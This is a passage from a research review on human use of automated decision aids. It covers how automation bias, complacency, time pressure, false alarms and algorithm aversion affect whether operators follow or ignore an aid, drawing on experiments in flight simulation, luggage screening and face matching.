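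In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The evidence includes another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students used the same simulator either alone or in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Across the experiment, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each type, and pairs did no better than people working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in their published account of crews. But the co-pilots were also busy, so the experiment provides little evidence against assigning someone only to check the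 aid. The 1993 single-task result suggests that doing so would help.

Students who learned beforehand about omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to each message, had no reliable effect, and nothing reduced omissions. These figures are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. A plausible reason for the difference between the two errors is that a wrong instruction arrives at a definite moment, when the operator can remember the warning, whereas an event that the aid fails to announce provides no reminder.

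### Reliability and task load in the Army study

The recent US Army experiment with 17 aviators varied the automation's reliability and the task demands. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the four trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the difficult stretches came in one of two orders. Neither reliability nor task demands changed how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability may have seemed "good enough" to people managing four tasks.

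The aviators' task scores rose by about one point for each additional 10% of the time they left the automation on. Their workload ratings did not fall, however, which Ranes and colleagues take as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. The students in Skitka's study also found the session no easier with the aid than without it.

This experiment is weak evidence for or against prediction 3, because Ranes and colleagues measured how much aviators used the automation but do not report how many of its errors the aviators missed. Each trial also lasted only about five minutes, while complacency in the 1993 experiments took about 20 minutes to appear. The result suggests that moderate differences in reliability may not affect whether busy professionals use automation, which is a problem for any account in which use closely follows accuracy.

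### How often should an operator check?

All these experiments count missed errors, so they are open to Moray's objection that infrequent checking may be the best policy. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations). They argued that calling an operator complacent requires a standard for how often a good operator would check.

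Skitka's first experiment shows why the objection is persuasive. The eight flights lasted 4,000 seconds in total and included 78 gauge events, each lasting ten seconds unless the student responded. To be sure of catching them all unaided, a student would have to look at the gauges every ten seconds, or 400 times, which is about five looks per event. The aid announced all but four of the events, but a student would still need 400 looks to be sure of catching those four, or 100 looks for each. Someone who also had a joystick task to attend to might reasonably decide that checking was not worth the effort.

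That defence is much weaker for commission errors. The aid issued 94 instructions, of which six were wrong. Checking an instruction took a glance at the relevant gauge or the map, or about 16 glances for each wrong instruction. If the students had been weighing the effort of looking against the benefit, they should have caught more of the wrong instructions than of the unannounced events, but they caught fewer. If they had been saving their attention for tracking the target, one might also expect them to have tracked it better than students without the aid, but they did not do significantly better.

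*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then finds the way with the lowest penalty. According to the model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, which counts against the idea that an aid that seldom fails needs only occasional checks. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people with other kinds, so they did fall short of a standard. But they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them worse as they got used to the automation, so the paper rejects it as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

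The conclusion depends on the weight given in the model to a missed fault relative to a look away from the other tasks. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set those weights and tell the participants what they are. An air-defence crew would have to compare the harm of missing a missile with the harm of neglecting forty other tracks, and it is hard to see who could give them agreed figures.

### Is complacency a folk model?

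A standard for checking would not answer Dekker and Hollnagel's broader criticism. Besides raising complaints about relabelling and falsifiability, *Human factors and folk models* argues that such concepts are easily stretched to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to put less weight on inferred states of mind and study the characteristics of performance. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later extended the criticism to the whole discipline, which they accuse of treating people as components of a machine-like work system.

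Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the earlier criticism in 2008. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure the disputed concepts through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can build computational models of them. They also argued that the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance. The distinction matters because high workload can explain poor performance only if researchers can measure workload without looking at performance. Parasuraman and colleagues defended the concepts of workload, trust and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), but not complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's guiding example.

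By that test, complacency is a weaker explanation than workload or trust. In the 1993 experiments, the evidence for complacency was the drop in detection that it was supposed to explain. A questionnaire on people's potential for complacency provides a separate measure. *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021), a review from the research organisation MITRE, describes a study in which 40 students took the questionnaire and worked on a similar set of flight tasks for two 40-minute sessions. High scorers did worse at monitoring the automation, as expected if the questionnaire measures complacency. But they also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand, and their scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses of attention and memory. The questionnaire may be detecting people who are absent-minded in general.

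Modelling better answers the charge of relabelling. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation that represents an operator as a network of simple units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect and the difference between constant and variable reliability. It also reproduces the effects of making the task more complex and of handing control back to the operator from time to time. Such a model breaks "complacency" into testable parts, although reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones.

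The dispute does not undermine the main experimental findings, because they compare groups that differ in one known respect and do not depend on the word "complacency". Busy people with steady automation missed failures that less busy people caught, as prediction 3 requires, and people with an aid missed events that people without one noticed. It is harder to show that these operators misused the automation, because misuse implies that they should have looked more often. The case for misuse is strongest for Skitka's commission errors, since checking took little effort and the students knew which source to believe. To show misuse in omissions, researchers would need to record where people look and compare it with a stated standard. Ranes and colleagues tracked their aviators' eyes during the Army experiment but left those recordings out of their analysis.

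## Does a deadline make people follow an aid more?

Prediction 1 was that people follow an aid more as time shrinks. Prediction 2 was that following it more helps when the aid is better than the person's own hurried judgement and harms when it is worse. Experiments that keep operators busy without shortening their time to decide cannot test either prediction. Since 2009, psychologists have tested both by limiting how long people can search an image or compare two faces with advice from an aid. The earliest results supported both predictions. Later experiments found smaller effects or none, but they differ from the early ones in ways that may explain this.

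### Rushed searches for targets

The first evidence came from Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. Participants tried to detect targets in a simulated uncrewed aircraft task with help from a diagnostic aid. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Hurried participants depended on the aid more than those who had time to evaluate its recommendations, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

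The rise in accuracy with a reliable aid is better evidence of greater reliance under time pressure than the fall with an unreliable one. Time pressure makes unaided people worse at finding targets, so accuracy with the unreliable aid would probably have fallen even if nobody had followed it more. Time pressure alone should also have lowered accuracy with the reliable aid, so greater reliance is the obvious explanation for the rise.

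Rice and Keller published a related study the same year, which Tunstall and Rice (2013) describe in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry tended to comply, and they did as well as the aid alone or better. Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible way to eliminate under-reliance on good aids.

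Students who first used an aid under time pressure kept complying with it when they later had time to overrule it, which suggests that lack of time was not their only reason for complying. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* reported this in 2010, from a study of 72 students and an aid that was 95% reliable. Each student completed two sessions, either or both of which could be hurried. Students whose first session was hurried did just as well in the second whether or not it was hurried too. The paper attributes their continued compliance to having learned that complying worked well.

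If the groups were equal, only about 18 students did the sessions in each order, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that part of a deadline's effect is learned. What people learn is useful if the aid stays good, but a crew that had practised at speed with an excellent aid might keep following it after an enemy found a way to deceive its sensors.

Tunstall and Rice varied both search difficulty and time pressure, and found that following the aid under time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. The formula behind prediction 2 implies the same. Suppose a deadline raises the share of decisions in which people simply follow a 95% accurate aid from 25% to 75%. If their own hurried judgement is right 65% of the time, following the aid more often raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the targets are so easy that their own judgement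 is right 90% of the time, the gain is 2.5 points.

### Luggage screening at 4.5 seconds

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports less encouraging results from two experiments on luggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray image. Some worked unaided, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image in the first experiment, and after they inspected it but before their final decision in the second.

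When advice came first, time pressure reduced people's performance with or without an aid, but when advice came last, time pressure reduced performance only for people without one. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The most important comparison for prediction 1 is with unaided people. In the advice-first experiment, this comparison gives no sign that time pressure made the aid more influential. In the advice-last experiment, it suggests that time pressure did, because something made up for the participants' poorer inspection and the aid is the only plausible explanation.

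Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, looked more closely at checking. Participants glimpsed the whole image, then could see only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each bag they searched. The 45 participants screened 240 bags, with either five or ten seconds per bag, and had an aid for half the bags. The aid was right 85% of the time, and in every 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

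Participants were right 90.4% of the time when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five. The time limit had a substantial effect, accounting for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%. Time pressure and the aid did not interact on any measure.

The search records support the same conclusion. People stopped searching once they found a weapon, so they uncovered more of the image when the bag held none. This difference was 22.7 percentage points when people had ten seconds and 16.8 when they had five, because hurried people gave up sooner on harmless bags. It was 22.0 points without the aid and 18.0 with it. Both time pressure and the aid made people stop searching sooner, but time pressure did not significantly increase the aid's effect.

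Rieger and colleagues point out that it made sense not to rely much on this aid, because people did better without it. Hurried participants were about as accurate as the aid, so following it more would have gained them little. But the aid did better than they did on sensitivity, which measures how well someone tells dangerous bags from harmless ones, separately from their general readiness to report a threat. The aid scored 2.59, hurried participants 1.96 and unhurried participants 2.81. By that measure, hurried participants missed a chance to benefit from the aid.

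Two features of the experiment may have hidden some reliance on the aid. Running out of time counted as answering "no threat", so a participant who meant to follow an alarm but answered too late would appear to have rejected it. The researchers also excluded three hurried participants who, in the second half of the experiment, either did not respond or made decisions without uncovering any of the image. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of searching, but someone who decides without looking may have given up or may be following the aid completely, and prediction 1 is about the second behaviour.

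### Less searching with a better aid

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (published online in 2022), Rieger and Manzey used a highly reliable aid. Participants looked for target letters in simulated medical images, again uncovering the image with the mouse. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other.

Time pressure made unaided participants less sensitive to the targets in both experiments, but it did not reduce the sensitivity of participants with the aid. People searched less under time pressure and less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey interpret as following the aid without thoroughly checking it. The reduction in searching is weak evidence for prediction 1, because people under time pressure search less even without an aid. The sensitivity scores are stronger evidence, because participants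 with the aid searched less under pressure without losing sensitivity, so the aid's advice probably contributed more to their decisions.

Even so, people with the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone, however much time they had. They checked the aid too little to catch its errors reliably, but departed from its advice often enough to lose some of its benefit. A single participant can therefore show signs of both misuse and disuse.

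### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested prediction 1 in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They recruited 129 people online to judge whether pairs of face photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants then gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. A real system had judged all 78 pairs correctly, but the researchers reversed its verdicts on six pairs that had been close calls.

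| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain (percentage points) | Answers switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |

The first-answer figures can be calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. Advice helped most when people were most hurried, as prediction 2 implies for a good aid. The difference between the gains at two and ten seconds was statistically significant but small (0.24 standard deviations). The same researchers had found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, but it was not statistically significant despite a large sample. They suspect people in that experiment were already too accurate for the aid to make much difference.

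The increase in switching supports prediction 1 less directly than it appears to because, as Hua and colleagues point out, hurried people also have more opportunities to switch. Their first answers are more often wrong, so they differ more often from an accurate system's. A rough calculation from the study's figures separates the effect of these extra disagreements from that of greater deference. Participants disagreed with the system on about 32% of pairs after viewing them for ten seconds and about 36% after two seconds. They switched to the system's answer in about 46% of those disagreements after ten seconds and 50% after two. On these estimates, more than half of the increase in switching came from extra disagreements, and the rest from greater deference.

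When participants disagreed with the system, it was right about nine times in ten. Participants who could not tell its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones should therefore have deferred to it every time, but even those with the least viewing time deferred only about half the time. This is disuse by the strategy-graded standard, and it explains why final accuracy stayed more than 12 points below that of the aid alone at every viewing time.

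Participants switched much more often when they were unsure of their first answers. When they had described an answer as a guess, they changed it to match the system on 30% of the pairs where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had said they were definitely right, they switched on 6.7% in both cases. Their accuracy differed across the three viewing times but their confidence was much the same, so they seem to have been largely unaware that hurry had made their judgement worse.

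The experiment limited only the time participants had to view the photographs. They could take as long as they liked over both answers, but the photographs were gone by the time they saw the system's verdict, so they couldn't check it against the faces. The experiment therefore tests what people do after a brief look at the evidence, not what they do when they lack the time to check advice.

### Advice before or after a first answer

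Rieger and Manzey concluded from their luggage experiments that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if people see its advice after making their own assessment. They can then use the advice as a second opinion to compare with their own. If they see the advice first, it may anchor their judgement, or they may spend their few seconds trying to confirm it.

Their medical-search experiments make it doubtful that timing is the whole explanation. The aid in those experiments reduced how much participants searched, so they almost certainly saw its advice before they had finished searching, yet it still removed the harm from time pressure. The two sets of experiments also used different images and tasks, so the reason for the difference in results remains unclear.

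Timing affects the kind of errors people make even without a deadline. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people compare faces without advice, with advice shown alongside the faces, or with advice shown only if it contradicted their first answer. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Both forms of advice improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. Participants who saw advice only when it contradicted them averaged 93.2% accuracy, slightly above the AI alone. They changed their answer in 44% of those cases, close to the estimates for Hua and colleagues' participants.

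In Kokje and colleagues' study, participants who saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of their decisions, compared with 2.1% when advice appeared alongside the faces. But this design introduced another source of error, because in a further 1.9% of decisions their first answer matched the AI's mistake and nothing prompted them to reconsider.

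Advice that comes last may also help less in an operations room, where one deadline covers forming an opinion, reading the advice and resolving any disagreement. Hua and colleagues' participants could take as long as they liked to consider the advice, and the time limit in the luggage experiments applied to inspecting the image.

### Queues and stress

Some people are in a hurry because others are waiting, even though no single decision has a deadline. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this with simulated customers who each wanted a joke. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes, then recommended one of eight others. They worked for five rounds of five minutes, and in the busy condition a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. According to the published instructions, pay depended on the customer's rating and on how long the customer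 had waited. Participants could click a button that showed an algorithm's recommendation and selected it for submission.

People used the advice more when the queue was busy and when the algorithm was better, which supports prediction 1. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly poorer ones.

Using advice did not always save time. In the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have earned them more in every condition. The paper describes them as averse to using the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. Following correct advice can save time, as the 2023 paper *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs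 in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* assumes, but people lose some of that saving when they deliberate over whether to accept the advice.

Experience may explain part of the queue's effect. In a 2022 working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder and colleagues found that the effect grew over time because busier participants had more opportunities to use the algorithm and see the results. This resembles the finding that students kept complying after a hurried first session. Both findings suggest that repeated decisions under pressure can teach people to follow a good aid. An officer facing a sudden attack may have had no such practice.

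Feeling pressured seems to matter less than being short of time. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) put 80 people, 75 of them on active military duty, through either a stressful procedure or a harmless version of it. The stressful version raised cortisol, a stress hormone, and self-reported anxiety. Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence, saw the answer of an "AI partner" and made a final choice. They worked with two partners, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but had been told that both were right about 90% of the time.

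Participants relied more on the better partner, but stress did not increase reliance overall. Stress reduced men's reliance on the better partner by 0.81 of a standard deviation when they did not know that correct answers earned money. This effect is large but comes from a small subgroup. Pandemic closures left McGuire and Bernkopf with fewer participants than they wanted, so they could have missed an overall effect as small as the one in the face-matching experiment.

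### What could reconcile the results

The studies probably disagree partly because some deadlines were more severe than others. Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. In their luggage experiment, people with ten seconds took about six and a half seconds to clear a harmless bag. A five-second limit cut that search short but still left time for much of it, so it may not have been tight enough to make people rely on the aid without checking it.

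A fixed time limit also puts more pressure on slow people than on fast ones. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes search studies that set limits according to each person's untimed performance. The luggage and face-matching experiments gave everyone the same limits, which may have rushed some participants severely and others hardly at all. Averaging over both groups would make the effect of a deadline look weaker.

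People also respond too little to changes in an aid's value. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and the researchers varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability. Performance with the aid was always below the best achievable, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The 2025 paper attributes this to people not increasing their dependence enough as the aid improves or the task gets harder. A deadline also makes a task harder, so one would expect hurried people to follow an aid somewhat more but still less than they should, as happened in the face-matching experiment. Rice and Keller's hurried participants, who matched or beat their aid, are the exception, perhaps because their deadline left them little opportunity to overrule it.

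Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure following. In Catalonia, for example, officials agree 96.8% of the time with a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. The 2024 article suggests that seeing the system's assessment first may anchor their judgement, but the agreement rate alone cannot show whether officials deferred to the system or would have reached the same conclusion without it. Switching, the measure used in the face-matching experiment, depends on how often people initially disagree with the aid. Reduced searching may only show that people ran out of time.

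Comparing people with and without an aid under the same deadline avoids most of these problems. In that comparison, advice made more difference under time pressure in the medical-search experiments and in the luggage experiment where advice came last, but not in the other two luggage experiments. The face-matching experiment, which compared people's answers before and after advice, found a small increase in the effect of advice. Prediction 1 is therefore right about the direction of the effect in some conditions, but none of these later experiments found that time pressure made people perform as well as the aid.

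### Does hurried following do harm when the aid is wrong?

The harmful half of prediction 2 has less support than the helpful half. In Rieger and Manzey's advice-last luggage experiment, time pressure did not detectably worsen the performance of people with the less reliable aid, although it did worsen the performance of people with no aid. This may not contradict the prediction, since even a mediocre aid might be more accurate than a person who has 4.5 seconds to inspect a suitcase. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports that people assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions were less accurate in accepting and rejecting advice with 12 seconds than with 25. That result does not show whether they accepted more bad advice or rejected more good advice.

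Hua and colleagues tested the harm directly using the six pairs that the system got wrong. After participants saw the wrong verdict, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its original level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. This roughly fits the idea that hurry makes people accept more errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two errors at each viewing time, because the researchers wanted the system to be about as accurate as modern ones. A less accurate system would have made more errors, but it would also have given people a good reason to follow it less. Hua and colleagues recommend using many more pairs of faces, so that an accurate system still makes enough mistakes to show whether hurried people accept more of them.

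## Why do operators ignore good aids, and does time pressure change that?

When participants in the face-matching experiment disagreed with a highly accurate system, they kept their own answer about half the time, even under time pressure. Prediction 4 was that people who have learned to ignore an alarm because it often sounds for no reason will still ignore it under time pressure. False alarms can't explain why people overrule a system that is nearly always right, so these two kinds of disuse need separate explanations, and time pressure may affect them differently.

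### How an accurate alarm comes to be mostly false

Parasuraman and Riley trace ignored alarms to how designers set them. A designer who fears missing an attack will set the alarm to sound at the faintest sign of one, so it will also sound for airliners and fishing boats. If attacks are rare, false alarms will far outnumber true ones, even if the aid seldom misjudges a track.

Suppose an aid detects 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Over 100,000 tracks, it would raise these alarms:

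| Hostile tracks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

The share of alarms that are true is *hb*/(*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *h* is the share of hostile tracks that the aid flags, *f* is the share of harmless tracks that it flags, and *b* is the base rate (the share of all tracks that are hostile).

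An officer should therefore doubt this alarm in peacetime and believe it during an attack, although the aid is the same. But a track the aid leaves unflagged is more likely to be hostile during an attack. About 1 in 99,000 unflagged tracks is hostile when 1 track in 1,000 is hostile overall, compared with about 1 in 890 when 1 in 10 is.

Making the alarm more sensitive can make matters worse. If the designer lowered its threshold until it detected 99.9% of hostile tracks but flagged 5% of the rest, it would catch about one more hostile track for every 100,000 peacetime tracks. It would also raise some 4,000 more false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms would be true.

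*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* uses the same arithmetic to explain why most collision warnings in cars would be false, even from a sensitive system. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that most warnings are false even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds, and that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all.

Whether an operator can reasonably ignore an alarm that is true 9% of the time depends on what responding involves. There are about ten false alarms for every true one, so a response is worthwhile if ignoring a real attack would do more than ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Calling the crew to their stations easily meets that condition. Firing may not, because the target will be harmless about ten times out of eleven. An officer who decides not to fire when this alarm is the only evidence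 is not disusing the aid, but one who doesn't look at the track probably is.

### Four ways to neglect an aid

An officer can switch an aid off, respond to it slowly, overrule it, or never call it up. Overruling is the easiest of these to measure. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* defines disuse as rejecting correct advice, which suits experiments where advice appears on every trial. That definition excludes muting an alarm or leaving the advice window closed, because the officer has not rejected any specific advice. An officer who accepts every alarm after ten seconds of hesitation would seem to be using the aid perfectly, although ten seconds may be too long when a missile is approaching.

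### Alarms that people can't check

The "cry-wolf" effect is the tendency to respond slowly to an alarm, or ignore it, after many false ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*) studied it in four experiments with 256 students, varying the base rate but not the alarm itself.

In the first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Depending on how common faults were, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its alarms were true. The students practised with the alarm and then learned its exact record. They had five seconds to send each container for reworking or let it pass, and could not check whether the alarm was right.

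By the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms when only 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. This cry-wolf effect was rational, because students lost the same number of points for a needless response as for a missed fault, so the best policy was to ignore an alarm that was usually false.

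Other students responded to some alarms and ignored others, which made less sense because they couldn't tell which were true. Earlier research on alarms had found that many people do something similar, called probability matching. If they believe that 70% of alarms are true, they respond to about 70% of them. If they choose which ones at random, they make the right decision 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas they would be right 70% of the time if they responded to every alarm. People can therefore disuse a good alarm even when they know exactly how reliable it is.

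### Alarms that people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm against an image of the container's contents. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group whose alarms were 90% true, where students often responded without checking. Checking left less time for arithmetic, so students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

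Manzey and colleagues then tried to bring the cry-wolf effect back. Making each check take about 14 seconds had little effect, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. When 10% of the alarms were true, students ignored most of them, and when 70% were true, they obeyed most of them without checking. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

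Extra work thus made people more likely to ignore the worst alarm and to follow better ones without checking. If a deadline works the same way, its effect on disuse will depend on what people already believe about the aid, because they will be more likely to act on that belief.

### False alarms, misses and wasted attention

In an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer first found signs that complying with an alarm is distinct from relying on its silence. If people treat the alarm and its silence as separate messages, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance.

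Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who kept a drifting marker on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

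| Aid | Time to respond to a fault, when the aid (if any) signalled it |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid trusted its rare alarms completely and responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. The effect of false alarms on compliance showed mainly in slower responses. Students with the aid prone to false alarms still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but took about four times as long as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

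False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a fault, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But during those silences they kept the marker on target less well than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they were still watching the gauge. They were also worse at detecting faults than students with no aid. Switching off such an aid would be sensible, so calling that "disuse" would be a mistake.

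The groups had only about eight students each, and one aid sounded 72 times while the other sounded 8 times, so the noise alone may have distracted people. Eye-tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, a simulated drone study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, gives the result some support. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that study drew attention to the raw data and away from other tasks. They suggest that false alarms do wider damage because people notice them at once but may not notice a miss.

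Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, students trusted the alarm's silence whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms they had heard. But the students had no gauge to check, so they could act on distrust of a silence only by reworking a container that was probably fine. Silences were also most often correct in the groups with the most false alarms, which could have hidden a spillover. Manzey and colleagues list several other studies in which false alarms affected responses to both alarms and silences, including one that Meyer co-wrote. Compliance and reliance are therefore worth measuring separately, but they are not independent. An air-defence alarm set to miss nothing may slow the crew's response when it sounds and also take their attention from other work when it doesn't.

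### Seeing an aid fail

People may also abandon an aid that rarely errs. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and err, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. They called this pattern "algorithm aversion".

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported a contrary pattern, which they called "algorithm appreciation". People moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. However, national security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

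The findings are compatible if people expect a machine to perform well but lose confidence when it errs, or if they prefer a machine to a stranger but prefer themselves to both. The soldier-spotting research shows both tendencies. Participants expected far fewer errors from a detector than from a human adviser, but most later staked their reward on their own answers. In another study that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 67% of students ignored an aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

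Seeing the aid's errors cannot fully explain disuse, because the same laboratory reduced disuse by giving participants feedback on the detector's superior performance, either after every photograph or at the end. People may reject the aid because they see its errors but not their own. Someone who spots a soldier that the detector missed knows that it failed, but when the detector finds a soldier that the person missed, the person may think it is a false alarm. An officer in a real engagement often gets no feedback, and could misjudge an aid in the same way.

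### Confidence in one's own answer

Operators overrule an aid only when they believe they know better, and that belief can be badly wrong. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, participants who described their first answer as "definitely" right were right 73.9% of the time, while the system was right 92.3% of the time. The published counts imply that when these confident participants were wrong and the system was right, they accepted the system's answer only about a quarter to a third of the time. Participants who called their first answer a guess did so in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of such cases.

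Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since guesses were right only 57.1% of the time, but not a good enough one to justify overruling this system. Even people who were guessing sometimes overruled it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found a similar loss in three experiments with an aid that was 93% reliable. People's performance came closest to the least efficient of the statistical models it compared, in which a person defers to the aid half the time whatever the evidence. Changing how common the targets were, or when the advice appeared, made little difference.

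Wanting to keep control may matter as much as confidence. When participants in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues learned that the detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71% of those who chose their own answers explained that relying on it would not have earned them more. That is true, but it is not a reason to prefer their own answers either. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that choosing their own answers gave participants an illusion of control.

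Their framework also implies that higher stakes lead people to rely on themselves, which is why they expected disuse in combat. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that people with more at stake followed more of an AI's wrong advice. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 X-rays. For some, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50; for others, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide but was no more accurate. A bonus of a few pounds does not come close to the risk of losing a ship and its crew, and both groups rated the task as equally important. Still, the result does not support the claim that misuse disappears when the stakes are high.

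### Does a deadline cure disuse or deepen it?

Disagreeing with an aid takes time, so a deadline might reduce disuse by leaving operators no time to disagree. The best evidence is the research that Tunstall and Rice recount, in which people ignored a highly reliable aid less when they were in a hurry. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of computer-assisted pathology, agreement with the AI's advice was also higher under time pressure, averaging 0.55 compared with 0.49 without it, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Hua and colleagues found a small shift in the same direction in a later experiment.

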